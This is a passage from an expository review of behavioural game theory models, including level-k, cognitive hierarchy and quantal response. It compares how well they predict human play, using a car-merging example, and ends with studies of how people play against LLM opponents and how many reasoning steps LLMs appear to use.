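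Estimates of τ are fairly consistent. Across 24 sets of beauty-contest data, Camerer and colleagues found a median of 1.61. In 60 estimates from other games, the median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The model also accounts for how people come close to equilibrium at the first attempt in some games. In market entry games, several players decide at once whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, and the number who enter usually roughly matches the room available. In the hierarchy, higher-level players enter where they expect too few others to enter and stay out where they expect too many, which brings the total closer to what the market can hold.

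The cognitive hierarchy model predicts guesses poorly in a beauty contest with two players and p = 2/3. The lower guess always wins, so the model predicts that everyone above level-0 will guess 0. People do guess 0 more often with two players than with three, but much less often than predicted. One sample of 24 community-college students guessed 54 on average.

### Adding errors, and beliefs about errors

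In the original cognitive hierarchy model, only level-0 players choose at random, so any player's mistake has to be explained as level-0 play. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, 22% of players are level-0. Crawford points out that estimates of this share are usually near zero in models that allow for errors separately.

Quantal level-k allows for mistakes by replacing each best response with a quantal response. In the merging game, a level-0 driver goes half the time. Against that driver, a level-1 driver would earn −4 on average by going and 0 by yielding, so under the logit rule with λ = 0.2 they go 31% of the time.

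A level-2 driver's choice depends on what they believe about level-1 mistakes. If level-2 drivers think that level-1 drivers never err, they expect going to earn 2, and go 60% of the time. If they know that level-1 drivers go 31% of the time, they expect going to earn −1.7, and go only 41% of the time. λ and the levels are the same in both cases, but a level-2 driver is more likely to go in the first and to yield in the second.

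In Stahl and Wilson's 1994 model, level-2 players respond to level-1 players who sometimes make errors, while in the model of Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, they respond to level-1 players who make no errors.

Quantal cognitive hierarchy combines noisy choice with a mixture of lower levels. In the version Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) use in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, one λ applies to every level above 0, and each level responds to the noisy behaviour of the levels below. Players correctly judge how noisy the lower levels are, and their only mistake is to think that nobody else reasons as far as they do. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 driver expects the other to go with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.39. Going would then earn −2.6, so the driver goes 37% of the time. A separate parameter adds level-0 players, so their share need not follow the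 Poisson formula.

Players may also misjudge how noisy other players' choices are. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009) studied a form of QRE in which players systematically underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. A level-1 player is an extreme case, since they assume others choose at random, which is equivalent to a λ of 0. The paper showed that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of this model, and found evidence of this underestimation in some of its experimental games.

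### The trouble with level-0

Predictions for every higher level depend on what level-0 players do, and the theory gives little guidance about that. In the merging game, a level-1 driver yields if level-0 drivers go more than a sixth of the time. If level-0 drivers went 10% of the time instead of 50%, the basic model's predictions for all higher levels would flip, so level-1 would go, level-2 would yield and level-3 would go. A driver who goes could therefore be level-2 under the 50% assumption or level-1 under the 10% assumption.

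Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, because this rule can be applied to any game without further knowledge. The assumption isn't always believable. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that few people would pick an option that always gives everyone a very low payoff, or expect others to pick it. Some researchers instead choose a level-0 rule by hand, such as honest bidding in an auction. This can be sensible, but it gives the modeller much the same freedom as choosing the error distribution in QRE.

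Wright and Leyton-Brown searched for a better general rule for level-0 play, using only information in the payoff table. Their candidate rules scored each option on features such as its best and worst possible payoffs, the fairest outcome it could lead to, and the payoff if both players chose it. The chance that a level-0 player picks an option is proportional to a weighted sum of its scores plus a constant that represents random choice. The data came from ten experiments with 142 games and 13,863 choices. In each test, they fitted the models to nine tenths of the games and predicted play in the rest.

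A rule with the four features just listed greatly improved the predictions of level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal cognitive hierarchy, even though the search for the rule had used only quantal cognitive hierarchy. Fairness had by far the largest weight. The two models without quantal response improved most, and the accuracy of all three became much closer, so part of their earlier difference came from an unrealistic level-0. A longer rule that also measured how good each option was on these features, instead of only marking the best one, improved predictions further, but by less.

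In the merging game, going offers the best possible payoff, while yielding has the better worst case and the better result if both drivers make the same choice. Fairness favors neither option, because either can lead to equal payoffs. The four-feature rule gives nearly half its weight to random choice, so its level-0 driver would go more than a sixth of the time and a level-1 driver would still yield.

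The fitted models imply that about 37% of people are level-0 under the uniform or four-feature rule, and 65% under the longer one. This conflicts with the view of Crawford and colleagues that level-0 exists mainly in the minds of higher-level players. In the two-person guessing games, random choice described at most 10 of the 88 participants about as well as any other rule. Those participants had first passed a test on finding best responses, which may have removed some level-0 behaviour. Some of the people whom Wright and Leyton-Brown's models label level-0 may also simply care about fairness, which would be a preference missing from the payoffs rather than a sign of shallow reasoning.

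A level-0 rule computed only from payoffs can't respond to anything else in a situation. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden tested this in 2014 with three games in which players tried to match each other, to avoid matching, or to hide and seek. Within each game, the options differed only in their labels, so a rule based only on payoffs must give the same level-0 behaviour in all three. They rejected the joint hypothesis that level-0 behaviour and the mix of levels were both the same across the games. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the mix of levels may have changed instead of level-0 behaviour. Either way, a designer can't safely fit the whole model in one setting and use it in another.

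Direct evidence on level-0 is also mixed. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman pressed people to make an early choice in a beauty contest and found that these choices were close to uniform. Burchardi and Penczynski had pairs of teammates exchange written arguments before guessing, and found starting points that differed significantly from uniform and varied between people. As the theory requires, people who reasoned further attributed to others much the same level-0 behaviour that actual level-0 players proposed.

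### Does a person have a level?

A system could estimate someone's level in one task and use it in the next if levels were a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this with two families of games, two-person guessing games and a new set of "undercutting" games. They found no correlation between a person's estimated levels in the two families. Which of two people had the higher level in one family didn't predict which would have the higher level in the other, and direct tests of strategic reasoning generally didn't predict levels either. Levels were fairly consistent within only one of the two families.

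Crawford and colleagues, commenting on an earlier draft, suspected that simplified instructions and the lack of a comprehension test had weakened the correlation. This could explain some of the inconsistency, but people outside a laboratory rarely pass a comprehension test before they interact with a machine.

Another reply is that a level was never meant to be a fixed trait. A person who can reason four steps ahead should take only two against opponents who seem to take one. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) changed what players believed about their opponents' sophistication in a beauty contest with p = 2/3, and found that guesses depended heavily on those beliefs. The level someone shows in a game may therefore be lower than the level they could reach.

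Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, built a model around this distinction. People act as if they weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning, which depends on the payoffs, against the mental effort it takes, which depends on their ability. This tradeoff determines their depth of reasoning, and their action depends on both that depth and their beliefs about how far the opponent can reason. In this model, the same person can look like level-1 in a game for pennies and level-3 in a high-stakes game against an expert.

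Some of the beauty-contest data fit this. When Camerer and colleagues compared games paying $4 with games paying $1, they estimated a τ roughly twice as high for the $4 games. But only 14 people played for $4, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Estimates also varied between groups, from 1.0 for a sample of chief executives to 3.7 for game theorists. Game theorists may find each step easier, but they were also playing other game theorists and had good reason to expect more steps from them.

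People's choices don't always match their stated beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked people what they expected their opponents to do in 14 games. Most stated beliefs resembled those of a level-2 player, who expects opponents to be level-1, but most choices were closer to those of a level-1 player. Anyone who infers a person's beliefs from their choices could easily underestimate that person's level by one.

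In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) use epistemic game theory, the formal study of what players believe about one another, to distinguish two meanings of "level". A level can be a limit on how many steps a player can reason, or a belief that everyone else is at a lower level, which makes further steps pointless even for a player who could take them. They give each player a level, which restricts what that player believes about the opponent's level, and a separate number for how many steps of reasoning about rationality the player carries out. The standard level-k prediction follows if a level-k player carries out at least k steps. An experimenter who finds that most people are level-1 or level-2 may therefore have measured what they believe about others rather than how far they can reason.

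They also proved that the levels predict little by themselves. Suppose that players believe only that their opponents are at lower levels, and that level-0 players might do anything. Then even a high-level player could choose any option that is a best response to some belief about the opponent. In the merging game both options qualify, so a modeller who knows that a driver is level-3 can't predict whether the driver will yield without specifying what level-0 drivers do.

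## Which model best predicts how people play against each other?

Models that allow for errors predict people's choices far better than Nash equilibrium does, and the most accurate simple models combine errors with a few steps of reasoning. Comparing these models takes many games because different models can make the same prediction in a single game. In the merging game with λ = 0.2, QRE and a quantal cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 both predict that a driver goes 38% of the time, even though only QRE assumes that drivers have correct beliefs about each other. Researchers have therefore compared the models across large collections of games. Most of these comparisons use initial play, meaning the choices people make when they first play a game, before any feedback.

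### Testing on games the model has not seen

A flexible model can fit a set of choices well by matching noise in the data, and it will then predict new choices badly. Researchers detect this with out-of-sample testing, in which they estimate a model's parameters from one group of games and score its predictions on another. Wright and Leyton-Brown held back a tenth of their games at a time until every game had served as a test, and repeated this ten times with new random divisions. They kept all the choices from each game together, so no model was tested on a game that had been used to fit it.

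When Wright and Leyton-Brown ranked the models by fit and then by prediction, a model kept the same rank only 45% of the time. One eight-parameter version of quantal level-k came fifth for fit and fourteenth for prediction. They also checked 1,805 citations of the papers that introduced the models and found 24 relevant earlier studies. Only nine of these compared more than one of the main models, and six of those nine measured only fit.

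Each model's score was its likelihood, the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. Likelihood can distinguish between models that get the same number of guesses right. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose option A over option B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% and one that gives it 95% both predict A as the likelier choice, so both are right 70 times. But compared with a coin toss, the 70% model makes these 100 choices about 3,700 times more likely, while the 95% model makes them about 30 billion times less likely.

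Nash equilibrium does very badly under a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took, so the unmodified theory gives the data as a whole zero probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players choose at random with some probability, estimated from the data, and play the equilibrium otherwise. Where a game had several equilibria, they reported the average score, along with the scores of the equilibria that fit the test data best and worst.

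### Six models and ten experiments

The comparison used 142 games from ten experiments, the same data that Wright and Leyton-Brown later used to search for a better level-0 rule. In most of the games, each player had three options. The models compared were Nash equilibrium, QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k and noisy introspection.

In Goeree and Holt's noisy introspection model, a player considers what the other will do, what the other expects, and so on without a fixed limit, but λ falls with each step. The deepest steps are so noisy that they amount to random choice, so adding more no longer changes the prediction. If λ starts at 0.2 and halves at each step, a driver in the merging game goes 36% of the time.

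Nash equilibrium predicted play worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten experiments and in the pooled data. Random choice made up well over half of its fitted prediction.

Quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with errors that are rarer when they lose the player more, did best on the pooled data, and in most of the experiments no other model predicted significantly better. Neither component was clearly better alone. QRE and noisy introspection, which model such errors, beat level-k and cognitive hierarchy on five datasets and lost to them on five others, including the pooled data. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy scored almost the same, which suggests that it matters little whether players respond only to the level just below theirs or to all lower levels.

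On the pooled data, the cognitive hierarchy assigned people's choices a probability about 10^90 times higher than random guessing did, and quantal level-k assigned one about 10^109 times higher. Exponents this large are normal with so many choices, and only the differences between them matter. For a version of quantal level-k with only levels 0 and 1, the ratio was 10^87, so including a second step of reasoning improved the predictions a great deal.

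The parameters of quantal level-k looked odd, however. With payoffs in cents, level-1 players had a λ of 0.16, but level-2 players behaved as if level-1 players' λ were only 0.05. People may underestimate how well others choose. But the low value could also arise because level-2 players expect to meet some level-0 players as well as level-1 players, a belief that quantal level-k can represent only as noisier level-1 play.

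Wright and Leyton-Brown tested 29 versions of the model. Among those with up to six parameters, the most accurate for their size were all quantal cognitive hierarchies, in which players expect their opponents to be a mixture of lower levels. This favours the second explanation, although some larger models improved when players could misjudge the noise.

They recommend a quantal cognitive hierarchy model with the same λ for everybody and a Poisson distribution of levels. It has only two parameters and scored 10^110.5, slightly above the original five-parameter quantal level-k model. A seven-parameter model scored 10^113.5, but its score varied much more between tests. For new applications, they suggest starting from λ = 0.20 (for payoffs in cents) and τ = 1.12, and re-estimating both where possible.

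On the pooled data, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate that τ in the original cognitive hierarchy model is between 0.70 and 0.76, which conflicts with the value of about 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggested. The lower estimate would make nearly half of all players level-0. In the original model, every mistake has to count as level-0 play, but even in the recommended model about a third of players are level-0.

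### A much larger test

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games, about 17 times as many games as Wright and Leyton-Brown had. Each player had two options. They generated 1,208 payoff tables and counted each one twice, once from each player's side. The tables covered nearly all the ways two players can rank the four outcomes, but left out games whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as matching pennies.

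The 4,673 players, all in the United States, each played 20 games online. They faced a new opponent in every game and saw no results until the end. Payoffs ranged from 1 to 50 points, each worth a cent, and one randomly chosen game determined the bonus.

For each game, the models had to predict the share of people who would choose each option. Zhu and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict these shares directly from the payoffs, without any theory of how people reason. They used the network to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. A model's completeness is the share of the distance between random guessing and the network that the model covers:

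completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network).

The supplement to Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint reports an average squared error of 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0073 for the network, and 0.0218 for a model that combined level-1 reasoning, quantal noise and risk aversion (a preference for safer payoffs over gambles with the same average). Compared with random guessing, that model reduced the error by 0.0657 and the network reduced it by 0.0802, so the model's completeness is 0.0657 / 0.0802, or 82%. Zhu and colleagues also computed completeness from R², which here measures how closely the predicted and observed shares rise and fall together, and averaged the two figures.

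A completeness score of 100% means only that a model predicts as well as the network, so a poor network would inflate every model's score. This network seems to be close to as accurate as possible. With about 39 choices per game, chance alone would produce an average squared error of roughly 0.004, more than half of the network's total.

Based on R², Nash equilibrium scored 22% in the published paper and 24% in the preprint. R² alone overstates its accuracy. Its squared error was 0.1625, worse than the 0.0875 for random guessing, because its predictions are too extreme. If Nash predicts that everyone will choose A and 70% do, its squared error is 0.09, while a guess of 50% has an error of 0.04.

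The table shows the completeness of the main models, first with the same parameters in every game and then with a neural network that adjusts the noise to each game. "Belief noise" means that people may think their opponents are more or less noisy than themselves.

| Model | Same noise in every game | Noise adjusted to each game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% | – |
| QRE | 76.5% | 80% |
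| Level-1 with quantal noise | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Level-2 with quantal noise | 76.5% | 84% |
| Level-1 with quantal noise and risk aversion | 82% | 91% |
| QRE with risk aversion and belief noise | 86% | 95% |
| Level-2 with quantal noise, risk aversion and belief noise | 86% | 96% |
| Mixture of levels with all of these, also adjusted to each game | – | 97% |

Most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium comes from adding payoff-sensitive errors, as QRE does. This change alone raises completeness from 22% to 76.5%. Replacing correct beliefs with a single step of reasoning then adds one percentage point. When risk aversion and belief noise are included, QRE and level-2 reasoning predict equally well. The comparison has no level-k model without noise, so it doesn't show how well limited reasoning alone would predict play.

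Steps of reasoning mattered more in Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison, where the second step made a large difference. This may be because most of their games had three options, which leaves more room for level-1 and level-2 players to choose differently. Every model still needed some randomness before it could be scored.

Both studies also suggest that people expect others to be noisier than they are themselves. In the level-2 model of Zhu and colleagues with game-specific noise, the average λ was 9.28 for people's own choices but 1.09 for the choices they expected from their opponents. As in quantal level-k, some of this gap may arise because people expect a few opponents to choose at random. Either way, someone with such beliefs will rely less than a QRE player on the other player choosing sensibly.

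### Noise that varies between games

When a network set the noise separately for each game, the level-2 model's completeness rose from 86% to 96%. Nearly all of the gain came from varying the noise in people's own choices. Completeness reached 94% when only that noise varied, but fell to 74% when only the noise people expected from their opponents did. So people find it much easier to identify the better option in some games than in others, even when the difference in payoff is the same.

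Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoff table that explain the differences. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops features with little predictive value, and combined the remaining features into a complexity index. Noise was lower when some equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. It was higher when payoffs were large or varied widely, when one player's highest payoff exceeded the other's, and when the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning to reach.

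Another feature, excess dissimilarity, measures how much a player has to trade off. It is the average size of the payoff differences between the two options across the opponent's choices, minus the difference between the options' average payoffs. In the merging game, going is worse than yielding by 10 if the other driver goes and better by 2 if the other yields, so the average size is 6. The average payoffs are −4 and 0, a difference of 4, so the excess dissimilarity is 2. It would be 0 if one option were better whatever the other driver did.

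By these measures, merging is a hard game. No outcome gives both drivers their best payoff, and level-k reasoning keeps alternating between going and yielding as the level rises. A λ estimated from easier games would therefore probably overstate how precisely drivers choose.

In the main experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index (correlation 0.21). The researchers then ran a preregistered follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, who also reported how certain they were that they had chosen well. In the follow-up, the index correlated at 0.23 with response time and at 0.24 with uncertainty. As in the main experiment, choices depended less on the difference in expected payoff in more complex games.

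These correlations are modest, and the features explain only about a third of the variation in noise between games. Some of that variation may reflect something other than difficulty. Inequality between the players' highest payoffs has the largest weight in the index, and if a player dislikes unequal outcomes, the resulting choices would appear as noise in a model that includes only money. The longer response times and greater uncertainty suggest that difficulty contributes, but they don't show how much.

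The study also pooled everyone's choices in each game, so it reveals little about differences between people, and the stakes never exceeded 50 cents. It does offer a partial explanation for why λ so often fails to carry over from one experiment to another. A designer can adjust for this by calculating the index for both games before reusing an estimate.

### Neural networks with a strategic layer

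A network that maps payoffs directly to choices predicts well but doesn't explain how people reason. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown tried to provide that explanation with their 2016 model, GameNet. It uses a neural network to describe level-0 players, and further layers build on that with steps of strategic reasoning. Surprisingly, GameNet performed best without the strategic layers. This could mean that people don't reason strategically in these games.

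d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. They proved that GameNet's supposedly non-strategic network can itself reason strategically. With the right weights, it finds the highest payoff the opponent could get from each option, marks the opponent's best one, ignores the player's own payoffs everywhere else, and chooses noisily according to what remains. That amounts to predicting an opponent who aims for the highest possible payoff and responding to the prediction. If the level-0 part can do this, a model that labels everyone level-0 may still contain strategic players.

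ElementaryNet prevents this by combining the two players' payoffs from each outcome into a weighted sum before the network processes them. If both weights are 1, the merging game's outcomes (2, 0) and (0, 2) both become 2. The network can then learn that it is good for exactly one driver to go, but it can't work out which outcome the other driver prefers and respond to that. With other weights, the sum can be the player's own payoff or the difference between the two payoffs. d'Eon and colleagues proved that no choice of weights lets the network predict what a sensible opponent will do and respond to it.

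The comparison covered 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies and was repeated for 50 random divisions of the games. When each network supplied the level-0 behaviour for a quantal cognitive hierarchy, ElementaryNet predicted as well as GameNet, and both did far better than a hierarchy with random level-0 players. Without the hierarchy, ElementaryNet did worse than the hierarchy with random level-0 players. Strategic reasoning is therefore necessary to explain these data, but one step was enough, since a hierarchy with only levels 0 and 1 predicted as well as one with a Poisson distribution of levels.

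The fitted models classified more than 70% of players as level-0, compared with 33% in models where level-0 players choose at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown had found a similar share, 65%, with their longer, hand-made level-0 rule. Much of what looks like noisy strategic play in simpler models may therefore come from players following a sensible rule without predicting what their opponent will do.

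These level-0 players take the other player's payoffs into account. When d'Eon and colleagues restricted the level-0 network to a player's own payoffs, it lost much of its advantage over random choice. People seem to consider how an outcome would suit both players without predicting what the other will do. A driver who yields may only have noticed that both cars going would be terrible for everyone, so yielding doesn't show that the driver expected the other car to go.

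In Zhu and colleagues' models, level-0 players still choose at random. d'Eon and colleagues suggest combining ElementaryNet's level-0 behaviour with noise that depends on the game. These are the two largest improvements on the standard models, so combining them seems worth trying. However, the combined model would be much harder to estimate for a single setting than a model with two parameters.

### Play with feedback

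With practice, people's choices might move towards Nash equilibrium. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) describes one way to represent this. Its Quantal Hierarchy model treats thinking about an opponent as a series of steps that use up a limited capacity for processing information. The parameter λ sets how precisely a player chooses, and γ sets how much of that capacity remains after each further step. Players' beliefs are consistent with one another when γ is 1, because no capacity is lost, but when γ is below 1, deeper reasoning becomes noisier and eventually stops, much as in noisy introspection.

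The model gives Nash equilibrium when γ is 1 and λ approaches infinity, and other settings give behaviour close to QRE or level-k. If people approach equilibrium in a repeated game, the model can describe their learning as a rise in both parameters, but this doesn't show that people do approach equilibrium.

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, tested how people play after plenty of practice. They used twelve games whose only equilibrium is mixed, the kind that Zhu and colleagues left out. In each of 108 groups, four people played one role and four played the other for 200 rounds with randomly changing opponents. They received feedback after each round and earned about €24 on average. Researchers have since reused these games with AI players.

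Even so, people's choices still differed from equilibrium. In the first game, row players chose Up 8% of the time on average, compared with 9% in equilibrium, but column players chose Left only 69% of the time, compared with 91% in equilibrium. In all twelve games, column players chose Left less often than in equilibrium, by 3 to about 35 percentage points.

Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and QRE with three less familiar solution concepts:

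- **Action-sampling equilibrium:** players remember a small sample of their opponents' past choices and pick the best response to it.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium:** players compare small samples of the payoffs they have had from each of their own options.
- **Impulse balance equilibrium:** players are drawn towards whichever option would have paid more last time, with losses counting double, and settle where the pulls in both directions are equal.

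Players in the sampling models also make errors, but because they have seen too few examples. The seven choices a player remembers, for instance, can easily be unrepresentative. Multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change which option is best against a given sample, so these models avoid the problem that λ depends on payoff units.

The original ranking put impulse balance first, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, QRE and Nash. Selten and Chmura fitted a single λ to all twelve games so that they could test QRE's predictions without refitting it to each game.

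QRE ranked low partly because of several errors in the original analysis. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected them in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, a comment on the original paper, and found that Nash clearly fits worst and the other four concepts fit about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance benefits from counting losses double. In data from other experiments, the other three behavioural concepts did better than impulse balance once they included the same loss aversion.

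Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in a reply also titled *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but disputed the conclusion that the models tied. In their new tests, both sampling models did significantly better than QRE over all twelve games, and no test favoured QRE over any of the three alternatives. They conceded that the tests do not strongly separate the four concepts. They also reported that, in their own data, adding loss aversion made the predictions of Nash and the sampling models worse, so the benefit found elsewhere may not generalize.

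Both sides agree that all four alternatives predict play better than Nash equilibrium. The evidence against QRE is weaker, because its disadvantage is small and depends on the games and the test. A more serious problem is that the fitted λ ranged from 0 to 3.62 across the data sets in the dispute. Different payoff units might explain part of that range, but the best sample size for action-sampling, which does not depend on units, also varied from 1 to 12. None of these models yet has a parameter that a designer could estimate in one experiment and rely on in another.

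### Where Nash equilibrium still predicts well

Nash equilibrium did comparatively well in two of the ten experiments Wright and Leyton-Brown examined. One of the two, by Stahl and Wilson, used fourth- and fifth-year finance and accounting students, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this unusual group may explain the result. People with relevant training may play closer to equilibrium, but one experiment is weak evidence for that.

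Nash equilibrium also predicts play better in some games than in others. In 2001 Goeree and Holt published ten games that people played much as Nash predicts, each paired with a slightly altered version that they played very differently. Wright and Leyton-Brown separately analysed the half of these data chosen to fit Nash. On that half, the equilibrium that best fit the test data predicted better than quantal level-k, but the average over all equilibria predicted poorly. Nash was therefore accurate only if someone already knew which equilibrium people would play.

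The complexity index suggests which games Nash equilibrium is likely to predict well. When one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, people make fewer errors and have an obvious reason to expect the same choice from each other. Nash should also predict well when each player has an option that is much better whatever the other does, because mistakes then greatly reduce a player's payoff and beliefs about the other player hardly matter.

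Nash equilibrium also predicts play well in some games where the equilibrium is close to even odds. This is weak evidence for Nash, because the other models make almost the same prediction in those games. In one of Selten and Chmura's games, for example, the equilibrium has Up at 45% and Left at 64%, and people chose them 45% and 60% of the time.

Merging has none of these advantages, because each driver prefers a different equilibrium and the best action depends on what the other driver does.

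## Do people play differently when the opponent is an AI?

In a laboratory beauty contest, people guessed lower against language models than against other people, largely because more of them chose the equilibrium guess of 0. A model fitted to play between people can therefore fail when one player is an AI. A person's choice depends on how strongly they respond to payoffs, which λ measures, and on what they expect the opponent to do, which can change when they learn that the opponent is an AI.

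Re-estimating λ doesn't solve this, as the merging game shows. With λ = 0.2, QRE predicts that each of two human drivers goes 38% of the time. If an AI car replaces one of them and also goes 38% of the time, QRE still predicts 38% for the remaining driver. But a driver who is convinced that AI cars always brake expects going to earn 2, and goes 60% of the time. A designer who keeps QRE's assumption of correct beliefs can't reproduce this figure, because going is the worse option against this car, and no positive λ makes people choose the worse option more than half the time. The best fit is λ = 0, as if drivers ignored payoffs. The designer would then expect half of all drivers to go even when the car has clearly committed to going, whereas a driver with λ = 0.2 who saw the commitment would go only 12% of the time.

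### A beauty contest against two chatbots

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, compared play against human and LLM opponents directly. They had 72 students, mostly from quantitative subjects other than economics, play a guessing game in groups of three. The guess closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. Each student first guessed against two other students and later against two opponents whom the instructions identified as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody learned any results until the end.

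The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the chatbots, and the share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Both differences were statistically significant. The extra zeros account for more than half of the drop in the average. If the guesses above 0 had still averaged 30.5, as they did against students, the overall average would have fallen to about 26.

People also adjusted in different directions. Half of them guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 on average, but 38% guessed higher, by 7 on average. Some of these changes may be noise. Even so, adding a step of reasoning to every player in a level-k model would probably move the predictions for many of them in the wrong direction.

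Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0, for instance because they knew similar tasks. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. This expectation is odd, because the three players would split the prize equally if they all chose the same number, whatever it was, and splitting the prize doesn't make it bigger. A level-k model can represent the belief that a machine reasons well by assigning it a high level, but the belief that it wants to cooperate is about its goals rather than how deeply it reasons. Both beliefs can lead people to choose 0 in a beauty contest, but they could lead to different choices when cars merge. A driver who expects the other car to cooperate has a reason to go, while one who expects it to be clever still has to guess which equilibrium it will pick.

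Practice may account for part of the result. Every student faced other students before facing the chatbots, and people can improve at this game just by thinking about it again. In three of the four sessions, students had played at least three other versions of the contest before this one, so much of that improvement had probably already happened. In the remaining session, this version came first. Without that session's 18 students, the difference between the average guesses shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer significant. Zeros still rise from 5.6% to 16.7%, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.066). The smaller sample also makes a real difference harder to detect. The evidence for extra zeros is therefore better than the evidence for a general shift to lower guesses. An experiment that randomised the order could rule out practice.

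The students who chose 0 had misjudged their opponents. When Barak and Costa-Gomes gave the same contest to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both models chose 50. Any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50, so a student who chose 0 won the same £3 as one who chose 30.

Players who misjudge their opponent can lose to stronger models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which the leading models of the time guessed about 18, compared with 37 for people. The students' average guess of 23 beats two opponents who guess 50 but loses to two who guess 18.

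### People against learning algorithms

People also adjust their guesses when their opponents are human. In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues on beliefs about sophistication, players guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. The reaction to chatbots may therefore be an ordinary response to opponents who seem clever, rather than specific to machines.

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people play a competitive game for 100 rounds against each of two opponents, with feedback after every round. Each player has two options, one of which can pay 100 points, the highest payoff in the game. In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses that option two-thirds of the time and the second player only one-third, so second players have to resist the option that looks best. Against other people, second players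 chose it 48% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45% in the next 100, and they usually earned less than their opponents.

In the experiment, 64 people in Lyon played one another, and 76 in Trento played two algorithms. The Trento players knew they faced a computer program that would adapt to their choices. One algorithm predicted a person's next choice from how often they had chosen each option before. The other also accounted for how its own moves affected the person. Both used settings that matched the average player in Lyon.

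Earnings did not differ significantly between Trento and Lyon for either first or second players. But among first players who reasoned more strategically than the median, those in Trento relied more on strategic learning, meaning their choices better fit a model in which people anticipate how the opponent will react to them. This difference could be due to the students rather than the opponent, since the two groups came from different universities.

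The comparison between the two algorithms doesn't have this problem, because each person in Trento played both. First players earned more and played closer to equilibrium against the simpler algorithm, while second players did about equally well against both. The Trento players could also correct a wrong belief about the machine over the rounds, which the students in the beauty contest couldn't do.

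### How many steps of reasoning do language models use?

To judge whether people's beliefs about AI opponents are correct, researchers also need to know how the AI plays. Several groups have studied this by fitting level-k and quantal response models to language models' choices.

Lee and Kader (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked six models for 100 guesses each in several versions of the beauty contest. They estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy, which is typically about 1.5 for people. All six models are now long out of date, but the pattern across versions is still informative. The first three columns of estimates are for 11 players:

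| Model | p = 2/3 | p = 1/2 | p = 4/3 | Two players, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.17 |
| o1-preview | 4.38 | 2.99 | 0.80 | 6.97 |

In the standard contest, GPT-4 seems to reason further than people do, but its estimated depth of reasoning falls by three-quarters when p changes from 2/3 to 1/2. Lee and Kader suspect that the models did so badly when p was 4/3 because they had mostly seen contests in which guesses move down towards 0. People's estimates can also fall to 0 when p is above 1, though, so the game itself may partly explain the models' low estimates. The highest estimate in the table is uninformative because its confidence interval runs from zero to infinity.

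Asking one model 100 times is also different from asking 100 people. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the standard contest, both ends of the 95% confidence interval for τ were the same to two decimal places, which suggests that its 100 answers were nearly identical. If so, its τ of 2.87 describes one repeated answer rather than a mixture of shallow and deep reasoners.

Teo tested whether changing a model's settings could make its choices vary as people's do, using 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings in Qwen 2.5, a family of fairly small, older models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, spread the choices out, but around a single level of reasoning that depended on the model's size. People show a mix of levels. In a repeated game about contributing to a shared pot, people's contributions fell over time, while the models' contributions stayed flat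 or rose. Teo concludes that each model plays at a fixed level that it retrieves for a type of game. This may not hold for other models. Qwen kept cooperating in an explicit final round, but Teo cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso in which models stopped.

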